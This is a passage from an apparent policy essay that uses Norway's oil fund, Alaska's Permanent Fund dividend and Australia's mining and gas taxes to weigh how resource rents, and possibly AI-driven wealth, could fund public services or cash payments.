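The fund's recent growth owes a lot to the shares of large technology companies. It returned 15.1 percent in 2025 on strong stock markets, according to NBIM's *Key figures*, and McIntyre credits Nvidia and Apple with helping it earn $184 billion in the first half of 2026. Digi.no's *Tangen* reports that in August the fund's chief executive, Nicolai Tangen, warned that a fall in the big AI companies would hit the fund very hard. Tangen said the risks used to differ from company to company, but now a single problem could seriously harm a great many of them.

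The fund's value fell by NOK 670 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but NOK 472 billion of that came from a stronger krone, according to EconoTimes' *Norway’s Sovereign Wealth Fund Posts Negative 0.5% Q3 Return* (2026). A stronger krone does not reduce what the fund can buy abroad, though it does reduce what its income can pay for in Norway. Shares gained 0.5 percent that quarter, while bonds lost 3.5 percent, as The Jakarta Post's *Norway sovereign wealth fund loses over $30 billion in 3rd quarter* (2026) reports. By early November the fund had lost about 8 percent in a little over four months, which Money.pl's *Wyparowało 160 mld dol. Norweski fundusz stracił 8 proc. wartości* (2026) attributes mostly to American companies.

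The fund tests its shares against several crash scenarios, according to *KI-Boom als Risiko* (2026). Meese (2026), in *Er det helt krise om KI-bobla sprekker?*, estimates that the fund could lose 35 percent of its value if the market collapses. That would reduce it from its September value to about NOK 14,300 billion, 3 percent of which is NOK 429 billion. The government would have to find almost NOK 180 billion a year elsewhere, about 8 percent of state spending, or withdraw 4.3 percent of the smaller fund.

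Tangen has asked Norwegians to prepare for worse, pointing out that shares fell by 80 percent after the crash of 1929. If that happened again and the fund's other investments held steady, the fund would lose about 58 percent of its value. That would cut sustainable spending to about NOK 280 billion, less than half the 2027 figure. Tangen also said that no country in history has kept such a large fortune over time.

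Under the guideline, governments should adjust over several years after a large fall in the fund's value, so that hospitals and schools do not face sudden cuts. This works if the market recovers, but if it doesn't, each year of delay uses up money that the fund can no longer replace, and the later cuts have to be deeper. The finance ministry acknowledges that the budget is more vulnerable to a lasting fall than it used to be, now that the fund pays for more than a quarter of it.

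Nag and Gjerde (2026) report in *Frykter ikke boblesprekk* that finance minister Jens Stoltenberg thinks the fund has to take part in both booms and busts. There is a good argument for this if the worry is that AI will replace workers. If AI companies end up with income that now goes to wages, a country that owns their shares receives part of it. If AI disappoints, the shares fall, but people keep their jobs and continue to pay income tax.

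However, competition could leave AI companies with little profit, as Price and Suresh point out. The fund would then lose money on its AI shares while the state lost its wage taxes. The fund's other holdings, such as shares in businesses that buy cheap AI, might gain, and it spreads its money over thousands of companies. The 2026 proposals for public funds that own AI companies would concentrate that risk.

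### Services instead of cash

Norway pays no dividend from the fund. The money goes into the general budget, and parties bargain over it every autumn. In November 2026 Labour and its partners agreed to use another NOK 7.4 billion, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026). The deal gives hospitals an extra NOK 1 billion, lowers the maximum price of childcare to NOK 1,000 and pays 75 percent of necessary dental costs for everyone over 75. It also funds a NOK 499 monthly travel pass in every county and cuts the tax on diesel.

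Divided equally, the total of about NOK 616 billion would give each resident NOK 108,000 a year, or nearly $12,000. That is more than a dividend from all the natural resource rent in the American example, and the fund could pay it indefinitely if returns hold up. But Norway would have to raise taxes on the mainland economy by about two fifths to maintain the same services, so an average household would pay roughly as much in extra taxes as it received.

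Services suit some needs better than cash. A cancer treatment might cost NOK 1 million, and most people won't need one in a given year, so an equal payment to everyone would be far too small for the few who do. Cash is better for people who need money for rent or food, and it goes to everyone, including those who rarely use a train or a kindergarten. It also makes each person's stake in the fund visible, which is how defenders of Alaska's oil dividend justify it. Norwegians can also see that they have a stake in their hospitals, but few could tell what part of the cost comes from the fund.

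Norway's choice depends more on wages than it may appear. Taxes on the mainland economy were expected to raise NOK 1,560 billion in 2026, nearly three times what the fund provides. If half of that revenue came from taxes on work and the work disappeared, Norway would need another NOK 26,000 billion invested at a 3 percent return to replace it, more than the whole fund holds today.

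## Alaska's oil fund and its yearly dividend

Alaska invests part of its oil income, as Norway does, but it pays some of the return to residents in cash. Each autumn, nearly everyone who lived in the state throughout the previous calendar year, including children, receives the same amount. The payments began in 1982, so economists have four decades of data on them. Some of the 2026 bills for public AI funds use the payments as a model.

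### How oil royalties became equal payments

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for drilling rights on state land near the Arctic coast, and the state spent it on infrastructure and social programs. Persily (2026), in *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years*, quotes a legislator who wrote in 1975 that people all over the state were asking what had happened to the money. By then companies were building a pipeline across the state that would bring in much more oil money.

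The state constitution does not allow legislators to reserve revenue for one purpose, so automatic saving needed an amendment. Voters approved one in 1976 by 75,588 to 38,518, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *A Legacy of Stewardship for Generations*. At least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties and lease payments now goes into the Alaska Permanent Fund. The state may invest this money, called the principal, but may not spend it. The fund's income goes into the state's general budget "unless otherwise provided by law," a phrase whose meaning was later disputed in a lawsuit.

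A royalty is a share of the value of the oil, regardless of what it cost to extract. At a rate of 12.5 percent, common on older Alaskan leases, a $70 barrel brings the state $8.75. The fund gets at least $2.19 of that, or about three cents for each dollar of oil, whereas Norway saves all its net petroleum income. Unlike Norway's cash-flow tax, royalties can also stop production. A barrel that costs $65 to extract earns its producer $5 before the royalty but loses $3.75 after it, so the producer would not extract it.

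Alaska's fund held $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, or about $124,000 per resident, compared with a little over $400,000 per resident in Norway's fund. A month later it held $87.9 billion, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans*. The drop matches the $4.0 billion the state was due to withdraw for its new budget year.

Legislators approved the dividend and repealed the state's personal income tax in 1980. Governor Jay Hammond and other supporters expected people who received a yearly payment to defend the fund against politicians who wanted to spend it. The first version would have paid $50 for each year a person had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. Two recent arrivals sued, and in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982) the US Supreme Court ruled that the plan violated their right to equal treatment. The state paid everyone $1,000 instead, which Persily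 calls an arbitrary, round number.

### The old formula and the yearly draw

From 1983 to 2015 the state calculated the dividend by a formula that is still in the Alaska Statutes. Officials add up the fund's realized income for the last five fiscal years, take 21 percent of the total and set aside half of that for dividends. If Y₁ to Y₅ are the five years' incomes and N is the number of recipients, each person receives

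½ × 0.21 × (Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄ + Y₅) / N.

If the fund earns $3 billion every year and 630,000 people qualify, the payment is $2,500. Adding up five years of income keeps one bad year in the markets from eliminating the dividend. However, realized income includes a rise in a share's price only when the fund sells the share, so the payment depends partly on when managers sell.

In 2018 legislators adopted a second rule, which lets the state withdraw a percentage of the fund's average value each year, at first 5.25 percent and now 5 percent. The average covers five of the previous six fiscal years, as Alaska News explains in *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), so legislators know the amount well before they write a budget. The withdrawal pays for both dividends and public services, but the law did not set each one's share. Legislators left the old dividend formula in place,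 although they no longer follow it.

Alaska's 5 percent withdrawal is high. Norway aims for an average of 3 percent, and Singapore spends half of what it expects its reserves to earn. The fund has to earn 5 percent plus inflation to keep its purchasing power. It returned 12.42 percent in the year to June 2026, but its average over the five years to July was 6.27 percent. After the withdrawals, that left little more than one percentage point to cover inflation, which was much higher in those years. New royalties of $535 million in the last fiscal year added only about 0.6 points.

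The state also has to take the whole withdrawal from one part of the fund, the earnings reserve. According to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials* (2026), the reserve held about $18 billion in June 2026, and the principal was worth about $74 billion, including gains on investments the fund had not sold. If the reserve ran out, the dividend and funding for much of the state's budget would stop, even though most of the fund would remain.

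After the 2023 fiscal year, the Juneau Empire reported that withdrawals had exceeded earnings in four of the past five years, and that independent observers thought the reserve could be empty within four years. Strong markets have since refilled it, with a record $8.2 billion of realized income in the last fiscal year. But legislators also kept about $1.5 billion in the reserve by skipping a transfer that would have protected the principal from inflation.

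Senator Bert Stedman has proposed cutting the withdrawal to 4.5 percent of the fund's average value. That would reduce the fund's $4.0 billion budget contribution by about $400 million, or roughly $650 for each dividend recipient. Legislators introduced 15 bills related to the fund corporation in 2026 and passed none of them, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *September 2 2026 APFC Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Packet* (2026).

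### What the dividend has been worth

The table compares dividends with typical income. Dividend amounts through 2022 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. Through 2008, the last column uses average income per person, from federal figures that ArcticStat (2009) republishes. For later years it uses 52 weeks of average private-sector pay, from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Average Weekly Earnings of All Employees*. The two measures give similar results for 2008, 4.3 and 4.5 percent.

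| Year | Payment per person | Share of a year's typical income |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | 5.1% |
| 1984 | $331 | 1.7% |
| 2000 | $1,964 | 6.1% |
| 2008 | $2,069 | 4.3% |
| 2015 | $2,072 | 4.1% |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 5.4% |
| 2025 | $1,000 | 1.5% |
| 2026 | $1,200 | 1.7% (of 2025 pay) |

The 2022 payment included $662 for energy costs. The 2026 payment included $200 for them, according to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). Even with that money, the 2026 payment was less than a week's average pay and one of the smallest the state has paid relative to income. After inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, KMXT reported in *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

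The payment matters more to families than these percentages suggest, because each child receives the full amount. In 2024 a household of four received $6,808, or 7 percent of the median household income of $95,665 reported by the U.S. Census Bureau (2026). A person who has received every payment since 1982 has collected about $55,000.

### Whether people worked less

Economists expect unearned income to make people work somewhat less. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested this in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). Every Alaskan became eligible for the dividend at about the same time, so Jones and Marinescu could not compare recipients with similar Alaskans who got nothing. Instead, they built a "synthetic Alaska", a weighted average of other states, with weights chosen to match Alaska's employment and other characteristics from 1977 to 1981. They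 then followed both until 2014 using a monthly federal survey.

Employment stayed almost the same in the real Alaska as in the synthetic one. The share of people working part time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, higher in the real Alaska. To check whether such gaps could have arisen by chance, Jones and Marinescu repeated the comparison for other states, as if each had introduced a dividend in 1982.

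The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu think the dividend led some people to work less, but also created jobs because recipients spent money in local shops and restaurants, which hired more staff. Their evidence is only suggestive. Employment fell in industries that sell mainly to customers elsewhere, such as manufacturing, but not in those that serve Alaskans.

Oil makes any such comparison hard. Alaska lost about 7 percent of its wage and salary jobs between 1985 and 1987, around the time oil prices crashed, according to figures republished by ArcticStat. A method with only five years of pre-dividend data might miss a modest effect among swings of that size.

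In *Universal Cash Transfers and Labor Market Outcomes* (2023), Andrew Bibler, Mouhcine Guettabi and Matthew Reimer avoided part of this problem by looking at the months after each payment. They also found that businesses hired more while some people chose to work less. On balance, an extra $1,000 per person shrank the labor market by about 0.8 percent over a year. Both studies found small effects, and both can be right because Jones and Marinescu estimated the combined effect of having a dividend at all.

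### Poverty, health and spending

The dividend has mattered most in rural Alaska Native villages, where there are few paid jobs and most goods arrive by plane or barge. *Resource Rents, Universal Basic Income, and Poverty among Alaska's Indigenous Peoples* (2018), by Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, estimates that about 22 percent of rural Alaska Natives were poor in the early 2010s, and that 28 percent would have been poor without the dividend. Federal surveys miss a large part of what families receive because they do not ask about the income of children under 15, so Berman added the children's dividends. The effect was stronger among older people, and it had weakened since 2000.

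Berman assumes that people would have earned the same without the payment, which fits the evidence on employment. But the national poverty line doesn't account for the price of fuel or milk in a remote village, so both percentages probably understate hardship there.

Studies of the dividend's effects on health reach different conclusions depending on whether they look at the weeks after a payment or at longer periods. Chung, Ha and Kim estimated in 2016 that an additional $1,000 in 1982 dollars, worth more than $2,300 in 2011, raised average birth weight by 17.7 grams. That is about half a percent of a typical baby's weight, but the share of babies with dangerously low birth weight fell by about 14 percent. Watson, Guettabi and Reimer linked an extra $1,000 to a fall of up to 4.5 percentage points in obesity among three-year-olds, a surprisingly large change for that much money.

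The payment also does some harm when it arrives. William Evans and Timothy Moore found in 2011 that deaths among urban Alaskans rose by 13 percent in the week after the state deposited the money. They found similar increases after Social Security checks and military paydays, and attributed them to people being more active when they have cash to spend. Paying monthly instead of yearly would therefore not remove the problem. In Anchorage, Watson and colleagues found 14 percent more police incidents involving drugs or alcohol on the day after payment and 10 percent more over the next four weeks. Property crime fell by 8 percent, and the changes were small over a whole year.

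Using records from a personal finance website, Lorenz Kueng found in *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018) that households spent about 25 cents of each dividend dollar on services and everyday goods within three months. High-income households spent more than half. This may be because a high-income household loses almost nothing by spending $1,000 carelessly, while a poor family of five may plan for months around its $5,000. If so, people who depended on a dividend would probably budget it carefully.

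An equal dividend should reduce inequality because it raises low incomes by a larger percentage. A payment of $4,800 to a family of four raises an income of $30,000 by 16 percent and an income of $300,000 by 1.6 percent. Yet Kozminski and Baek reported in *Energy Economics* in 2017 that larger dividends were associated with higher inequality in Alaska. I would not put much weight on that result, since the formula paid more after years of strong stock markets, which also make shareholders richer.

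### Why a week's pay is a poor guide to life without wages

Nearly everyone in these studies had other income. A worker who quit a job with average pay in 2025 would have given up about $68,600 and kept a $1,000 dividend, so it is unsurprising that few people quit. The research shows that a small, equal payment does little harm to employment. That is useful to know today, but a dividend's effect on people's willingness to work would hardly matter if machines did most paid work.

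One of the main findings, that employment held up, might not apply at all once AI can replace most workers. Jones and Marinescu believe it held up because Alaskans spent their dividends at local businesses, which then hired more people. If those businesses could use machines instead, the same spending would create few jobs.

Alaska's dividend comes from oil companies and from investments around the world, so residents pay no tax to fund it. A national dividend funded by a land tax would take money from some residents to pay others, and the Alaskan studies measure only the effect of receiving a dividend.

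Alaska has never paid a livable dividend, so its experience cannot show what one would do. Four dividends of $1,000 equal about an eighth of the national poverty line for a family of four. If Alaska paid out its whole $4.0 billion withdrawal and spent none of it on services, each resident would receive about $5,400. That is somewhat more than the $4,400 each American would receive from a 5 percent share of national income, but a family of four with no other income would still be about a third below the poverty line.

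### The 2016 veto and the court ruling

The dividend lost its protection after oil prices collapsed in 2014 and left the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed half of the money legislators had approved for dividends. The payment was $1,022 instead of the little over $2,000 the formula would have given.

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former senators sued. The 1976 amendment sent the fund's income to the general budget "unless otherwise provided by law," which they argued let legislators reserve it for dividends by ordinary law. They said the dividend formula was such a law, so the state owed the full amount.

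The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this in August 2017. It held that the amendment exempted the royalties that go into the fund from the ban on reserving revenue, but not the income that the fund earns. Legislators therefore have to vote each year to spend a particular sum on dividends, and the governor can veto it. The formula remained in law but was not binding.

Alaskans had thus treated the dividend as a right for more than three decades, although legally it was closer to a yearly budget item. The principal is much safer because only voters can remove its protection. Supporters have tried to give the dividend the same protection, but in April 2024 the state House rejected a constitutional amendment that would have guaranteed it, the Juneau Empire reported.

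### Dividends, schools and an income tax

Once the state began using the fund's income to pay for services, each dollar spent on dividends left less for those services. The fund now supplies about two thirds of the revenue that legislators can spend freely, according to Alaska News. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Brooks, 2025) reports that the state expected that year's dividend to cost $685 million. Only the education department, at $1.4 billion, and the health department, at $1.1 billion, cost more.

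Governor Mike Dunleavy, who won office in 2018 on a promise of full dividends, proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025, but legislators approved $1,000. His proposal would have cost roughly $1.8 billion more, a difference larger than the whole education budget. That year, legislators also overrode his veto of an increase in school funding.

Dunleavy had tried to prioritize the dividend over other spending in 2019, when he vetoed about $444 million of spending, including $130 million for the state university. Opponents began a campaign to recall him, and he later restored part of the money. That year's dividend was $1,606, far below the amount set by the formula.

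Higher oil prices eased the conflict between school funding and dividends in 2026. Smith (2026), in *Alaska schools set to receive $115M in war-driven oil revenue bonus*, describes how schools gained from a wartime surplus. The $115 million is about what the state spent on the $200 energy payments, so both schools and dividend recipients benefited, but neither can count on another surplus.

The state could avoid much of this choice by taxing income again. The state House passed an income tax in 2017, but the Senate voted it down. Cutting every dividend by $1,000 takes $4,000 from a family of four, whatever it earns. An income tax of about 2 percent would raise a similar amount, but it would cost a family earning $40,000 about $800 and a family earning $400,000 about $8,000. It would also apply to people who live elsewhere and fly in to work in Alaska.

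Keithley (2026), in *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, campaigns against dividend cuts on these grounds. He points out that the middle fifth of American households by income received about $1,300 each from interest, dividends, rent and other property in 2024, compared with $10,200 for the top fifth. A family of four's Permanent Fund dividends are several times that $1,300. Keithley leaves out what the services are worth to the same families, and poorer people rely heavily on public schools and clinics.

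If AI removed most wages, Alaska could no longer settle the dispute over dividends and public services by taxing income from work. It would have to divide the fund's income and the state's oil revenue between the two, or tax property and capital.

### Whether the dividend created its own defenders

For a long time, Hammond's prediction looked right. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed using some of the fund's earnings to balance the budget, even if the state paid dividends first. Legislators followed the formula for another 16 years.

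The dividend's defenders then failed to stop one governor's veto, and they have not restored the formula in the ten years since. They have kept some influence over the amount, which averaged $2,062 in election years and $1,142 in other years between 2021 and 2026. Politicians evidently think voters notice the dividend, but voters' attention has brought occasional large payments instead of a dependable income.

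One explanation is that many people who want a large dividend also oppose the taxes that would help fund it. A 2017 survey for the Economic Security Project, a group that supports cash payments, found that nearly two thirds of Alaskans would rather pay an income tax than lose the dividend. But the proposal was never to end the dividend. Legislators could cut it by a few hundred dollars at a time, and few people will organize against a cut that small when a new tax or a closed school would anger them more.

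The argument that the dividend protects Alaska's oil fund is weaker than its supporters suggest. The dividend may have helped, since anyone who proposed spending the principal would have faced hundreds of thousands of angry recipients. But Norway has built a much larger fund without paying a dividend, and Alaska's constitution would have protected the principal anyway.

People would defend a dividend large enough to live on more strongly, because they would have far more to lose. But it would also be the largest item in the budget, and so the most tempting to cut in a crisis. When Walker's veto halved the payment in 2016, the average worker lost about a week's pay. A similar veto in an economy without wages would take away half of many people's income, so a country that relied on a dividend would need a stronger legal guarantee than Alaska's formula provided.

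## Australia's failed mining tax and the shifting of profits

Australia tried to tax the rent from its mines in 2010, after Chinese demand had made iron ore and coal very profitable. By then, the market prices of shareholders' mines included the profits expected from the boom. Parliament eventually passed a tax that raised about 3 percent of the government's original forecast for the tax's first two years, and then repealed it.

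### The campaign against the 2010 proposal

Prime Minister Kevin Rudd's Labor government announced the Resource Super Profits Tax on 2 May 2010. It would have taken 40 percent of mining profit above a normal return. The government would also have refunded the royalties that companies pay to the Australian states and shared the companies' losses, much as Norway does with its oil tax. The federal budget, released nine days after the announcement, already included 12 billion Australian dollars in expected revenue from the tax's first two years. A 2013 inquiry by the Senate Economics References Committee, which was hostile to Labor, found that ministers had consulted neither the industry nor the states.

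Mining companies objected that the tax would apply to mines they had already built. They also doubted that a government would keep paying refunds on losses, and without those refunds such a tax discourages risky investment.

The mining industry spent just over A$22 million on advertising and public relations in six weeks, according to London Mining Network's *HOW much does it cost to bring down a prime minister?* (2011). The Minerals Council of Australia, the industry's national body, spent A$17.2 million of that, mainly on television, and BHP Billiton spent A$4.2 million. The government had an advertising budget of A$38 million, according to Business News' *Lobbyists pitched industry view against gov’t*, so money alone does not explain why it lost the argument.

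On 24 June, 53 days after the announcement, Labor's members of parliament replaced Rudd with his deputy, Julia Gillard. The mining campaign was one of several causes. Rudd had already lost support in the polls after shelving a carbon trading scheme in April, and many colleagues disliked the way he ran the government.

Gillard's ministers took eight days to reach a deal with BHP Billiton, Rio Tinto and Xstrata, three of the more than 300 companies involved. The new Minerals Resource Rent Tax covered only iron ore and coal, at an effective rate of 22.5 percent, and it carried losses forward instead of refunding them. Treasury had expected the first version to raise A$99 billion over nine years. It expected the new tax to raise A$38.5 billion, even though it now assumed higher mineral prices. The A$60.5 billion drop in forecast revenue was about 2,750 times what the industry had spent on its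 campaign.

### Three billion forecast, millions collected

The tax took effect on 1 July 2012. In its first six months it raised A$126 million, or A$88 million after subtracting the company tax it displaced. The latest forecast at the time was A$2 billion for the full year. By July 2014 it had raised A$340 million, according to *Repeal of the Minerals Resource Rent Tax* (Cormann and Hockey, 2014), a statement by the two ministers who were abolishing it. Fewer than 20 companies had paid anything, while more than 125 others had to do the paperwork without owing any tax. The tax office had spent over A$50 million on administration.

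The Labor government had meanwhile committed more than A$17 billion over four years to measures linked to the tax, including A$4.7 billion for families with children at school. The conservative Coalition won the 2013 election after promising repeal, and its ministers could argue that the country was borrowing to pay for these measures. Parliament repealed the tax in September 2014. A government that promised a fixed dividend before it had collected any rent could face the same criticism.

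### How a starting value removes the taxable profit

The most generous concession let companies write off the value of an existing mine over its remaining life, up to 25 years. They could choose to use the mine's market value on 1 May 2010 instead of its value in their accounts.

*Explaining the revenue shortfall*, a chapter of the Australian Senate inquiry's report, includes an example from two accounting professors, Peter Carey and Neil Fargher, of a mine that cost A$100 million to build but would now sell for A$350 million. Suppose this mine has ten years of ore left, sells A$80 million of ore a year, has annual running costs of A$30 million and pays its state a royalty of 7.5 percent of sales, or A$6 million a year. The table leaves out interest on the company's unrecovered costs.

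| A$ million a year | 40% tax, cost written off | 22.5% tax, cost written off | 22.5% tax, market value written off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales less running costs | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Write-off for the mine | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Taxable profit | 40 | 40 | 15 |
| Tax before royalties | 16 | 9 | 3.4 |
| Credit for royalties | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Tax owed | 10 | 3 | 0 |

The first column roughly follows Rudd's proposal and the last one follows the tax that Parliament passed. The write-off is so large because buyers price a mine by the profit they expect from it. A buyer who wants a 7 percent return values A$50 million a year for ten years at A$350 million. A company that subtracts the mine's market value is therefore subtracting the expected rent. Economists Henry Ergas and Jonathan Pincus told the inquiry that revenue would depend on how far profits exceeded what the market had expected on 1 May 2010.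 Britain's increment value duty had a similar weakness, since it taxed only gains made after April 1909.

Treasury's forecasts assumed that companies would write off about A$360 billion over roughly 19 years. These deductions, about A$19 billion a year, would cancel A$4.3 billion of tax annually, more than the tax was first forecast to raise in its opening year. Treasury could do little to check the assumption, because companies did not have to declare their starting values until they filed their tax returns.

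Some allowance for old mines was reasonable. Ergas and Pincus argued that companies had built some of them decades earlier, when prices were much lower, so a tax based on the mines' book value would have treated ordinary returns as rent. Ross Garnaut, who helped invent the resource rent tax, accepted the need for an allowance but called these terms "extreme in their generosity to highly profitable established mines." Letting companies write off the original cost, adjusted for inflation, would have solved much of the problem and kept the boom's gains taxable.

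The date on which a government fixes starting values also matters. If it did so before investors expected AI to make minerals scarcer, it could tax most of the later increase in rent without reducing the present value of anyone's shares. In 2010, Australian mining share prices already reflected the boom.

### Royalties and falling prices

The federal government credited state royalties against the mining tax dollar for dollar, including any later increases. If a company owed the federal tax, its state could collect another A$1 million in royalties and the federal government would bear the cost. Five of the six states raised their royalties on iron ore or coal after the deal. Western Australia raised its rate on one type of iron ore from 5.625 to 7.5 percent.

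Labor blamed the shortfall mainly on lower mineral prices and a strong Australian dollar. Officials from Western Australia replied that their forecast of iron ore royalties had fallen by only 11 percent, while the forecast for the mining tax had fallen by 33 percent. That comparison proves little, because a royalty takes a share of sales and so falls by a smaller percentage than a tax on profit when prices drop. If the price of ore falls from A$120 to A$107 a tonne and it costs A$80 to produce, sales revenue falls by 11 percent but profit falls by a third.

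Other evidence links the low revenue more clearly to the tax's design. Treasury head Martin Parkinson testified that the A$2 billion forecast already allowed for changes in prices, exchange rates and royalties. When the price of iron ore later rose above US$130 a tonne, the half-year profits of the three biggest iron ore miners rose by 81 percent. But only BHP had to pay the tax, according to *Australia’s mining tax expected revenue continues to disappoint*.

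Rudd's version would not have provided a steady income either. Deloitte Access Economics estimated that it would have cost the government about A$900 million in the second half of 2012, because companies would have received refunds of their royalties. The tax was designed to have the government share losses in bad years, though the Minerals Council presented the estimate to the inquiry as an argument against it. A government could not pay a regular dividend straight from such a tax and would need a fund to smooth the payments.

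### Three ways to move profit out of reach

Most of the mining tax's lost revenue came from deductions that Parliament had allowed. Companies can also lower their tax through profit shifting, which means reporting profit in a lower-taxed place or activity without moving the business itself.

A mining company can reduce its taxable profit by selling its output cheaply to an affiliate. Several large miners sell Australian ore through their own marketing companies in Singapore, which resell it to steel mills. If the marketing company keeps US$2 a tonne for work worth 50 cents, US$1.50 of profit a tonne escapes Australian tax, or US$300 million a year on 200 million tonnes. BHP agreed in 2018 to pay A$529 million to settle a long dispute with the Australian tax office over its Singapore company. Norway's reference prices prevent such underpricing of crude oil, but many minerals go straight to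 another part of the same company for processing, so there is no outside sale to use as a guide to their value.

Borrowing from an affiliate at high interest has the same effect. In 2003 the Australian business of the oil company Chevron set up an American subsidiary, which borrowed about US$2.5 billion at roughly 1.2 percent with a guarantee from Chevron's parent company. The subsidiary lent the money to the Australian business in Australian dollars at about 9 percent. Part of the gap reflected higher interest rates in Australia. The Australian business deducted the interest from its taxable profit and received the subsidiary's earnings as tax-free dividends.

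In April 2017 an Australian appeals court ruled against Chevron. The court held that an independent company in the same position would have borrowed with its parent's backing and paid less interest. Chevron faced a bill of about A$340 million, including interest and penalties, and dropped its final appeal that August. On a A$1 billion loan, for example, paying 9 percent interest instead of 5 percent adds A$40 million a year to deductions and saves A$12 million a year in tax at Australia's 30 percent company rate.

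Companies can also move profit between activities inside one country. Australia's mining tax applied to the value of ore just after extraction, but companies sell it at the port, after carrying it on their own railways. Suppose ore sells for A$100 a tonne and costs A$40 to dig up and A$25 to transport. If the company claims a return of A$15 on its railway and port, the mine's profit is A$20. If it claims A$25, the mine's profit is A$10 and the tax halves. Charging the mine more of the shared costs, such as a head office, also lowers its profit. Fargher told the inquiry that companies could choose from at least half a dozen defensible methods.

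### How much profit shifting costs

Beer and Devlin (2021), in *Is There Money on the Table?*, estimated the loss worldwide for the International Monetary Fund. They combined reports by more than 600 multinational groups on what they pay each government with a database of 74 countries' resource revenue from 2000 to 2018. They then asked whether a group reports less profit than expected in countries where tax rates are higher than in the other places it operates. In simplified form, they estimated

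log(profit) = β × (local tax rate − average rate at the group's other affiliates) + controls.

The controls include a group's fixed assets, since a company with bigger mines should earn more. A negative β means that higher-taxed operations report less profit than expected for their size. Beer and Devlin found that each percentage point of company tax lowers reported profit by slightly over 3 percent.

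Reported profit is about half as sensitive to tax rates in countries that limit how much interest companies can deduct. Beer and Devlin found no reliable effect from laws that only require affiliates to charge each other market prices, perhaps because many tax offices do not enforce them.

The estimated revenue loss is the sensitivity multiplied by the tax gap, the taxable profit and the tax rate. If a mining country taxes profit at 30 percent and the companies' other affiliates pay 25 percent on average, the country loses about $92 million of revenue for each $1 billion of taxable profit when it has no limits on interest deductions. With limits, it loses about $43 million. Across 138 countries, the estimated loss was about US$44 billion a year between 2015 and 2018, of which emerging economies accounted for US$41 billion.

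These figures are uncertain. Beer and Devlin used each country's general company tax rate, although many mining and oil companies pay special rates. In one of their stricter tests, which compared each group and each country only with itself, the sensitivity fell to about 1.2 and they could not distinguish it from zero. At that sensitivity, the estimated losses would shrink in proportion. The IGC policy brief *Extractive windfalls and profit shifting risks* adds that profit shifting grows during commodity booms, which is when governments expect rent taxes to bring in substantial revenue.

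The estimated loss for the 30 advanced economies together is only US$1.2 billion. The method does not capture profit moved between activities within a country, but the estimate suggests that Australia has lost more rent through its own tax laws than through foreign subsidiaries.

### Why gas exporters paid so little

Australia's older Petroleum Resource Rent Tax shows how that can happen. Since the 1980s it has taken 40 percent of the profit from most offshore oil and gas. Like Garnaut's design, it lets companies carry their costs forward with interest.

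Until 2019, unused deductions for exploration costs could earn interest each year at the government bond rate plus 15 percentage points. With bonds at 4 percent, A$1 billion spent on exploration would become a deduction of A$5.7 billion after ten years. Liquefied natural gas (LNG) export projects often take longer than that to go from discovery to full production. By 2016, oil and gas companies had built up about A$238 billion of unused deductions. When deductions grow much faster than a company's cost of capital, the tax exempts part of the rent as well as the normal return.

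No gas export project paid the tax before 2023, according to research cited in The Point's *60 leading economists urge Albanese government to tax gas exports* (2026). The Point is a news site run by the Australia Institute, a think tank that campaigns for higher gas taxes. Parliament lowered the interest rates from 2019. Since July 2023 it has also limited LNG producers' deductions to 90 percent of their receipts, so producers covered by the limit pay at least 4 percent of receipts in tax.

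### The campaign for a gas export tax

Critics want a simpler tax of 25 percent on the value of gas exports. The Australia Institute's *Australia's Gas Giveaway* estimates that it would raise A$17 billion a year, or about A$600 per Australian. That is close to a quarter of recent export sales, so it appears to be a gross figure, before subtracting any loss in other tax revenue. If companies could deduct the new tax from the profit on which they pay 30 percent company tax, the government would gain closer to A$12 billion.

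An export tax is easy to collect because officials need to know only how much gas left the country and what it was worth. It also lowers prices at home. If liquefying and shipping costs are ignored, an exporter who sells gas abroad for A$12 a unit would keep A$9 after the tax, and so would accept any Australian offer above A$9.

But like Alaska's royalties, the tax ignores production costs, so companies might not develop some new fields that would otherwise be worthwhile. Existing fields would keep producing because their owners have already paid for the wells and plants. Kevin Gallagher, head of the gas producer Santos, asked the government in September 2026 to rule out the tax because investors kept asking about it, according to The Point's *Santos CEO urges Albanese to rule out gas export tax*. Changing the petroleum tax's deductions would collect more rent with less risk to new fields,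 but that tax would still depend on companies' accounts.

The campaign for a gas tax spread widely in early 2026. Independent senator David Pocock's videos drew almost 10 million views on Instagram, and the Senate set up a committee on gas taxes in March. Clive Palmer, a mining billionaire whose party helped repeal the mining tax in 2014, supported the gas tax. Gas companies responded with heavy advertising (Gohman 2026, *What we found out about the gas tax it’s not good*).

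Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, whose Labor party had faced a campaign against its mining tax in 2010, rejected the export tax before the May budget, calling it the "worst possible time" to risk relations with major trading partners. Labor instead proposed making LNG exporters reserve gas for Australian customers. In October, after industry lobbying, it agreed to limit the resources minister's power to change how much gas each company must reserve, according to The Queenslander's *Gas lobby gets its wish as Labor changes reserve scheme* (2026).

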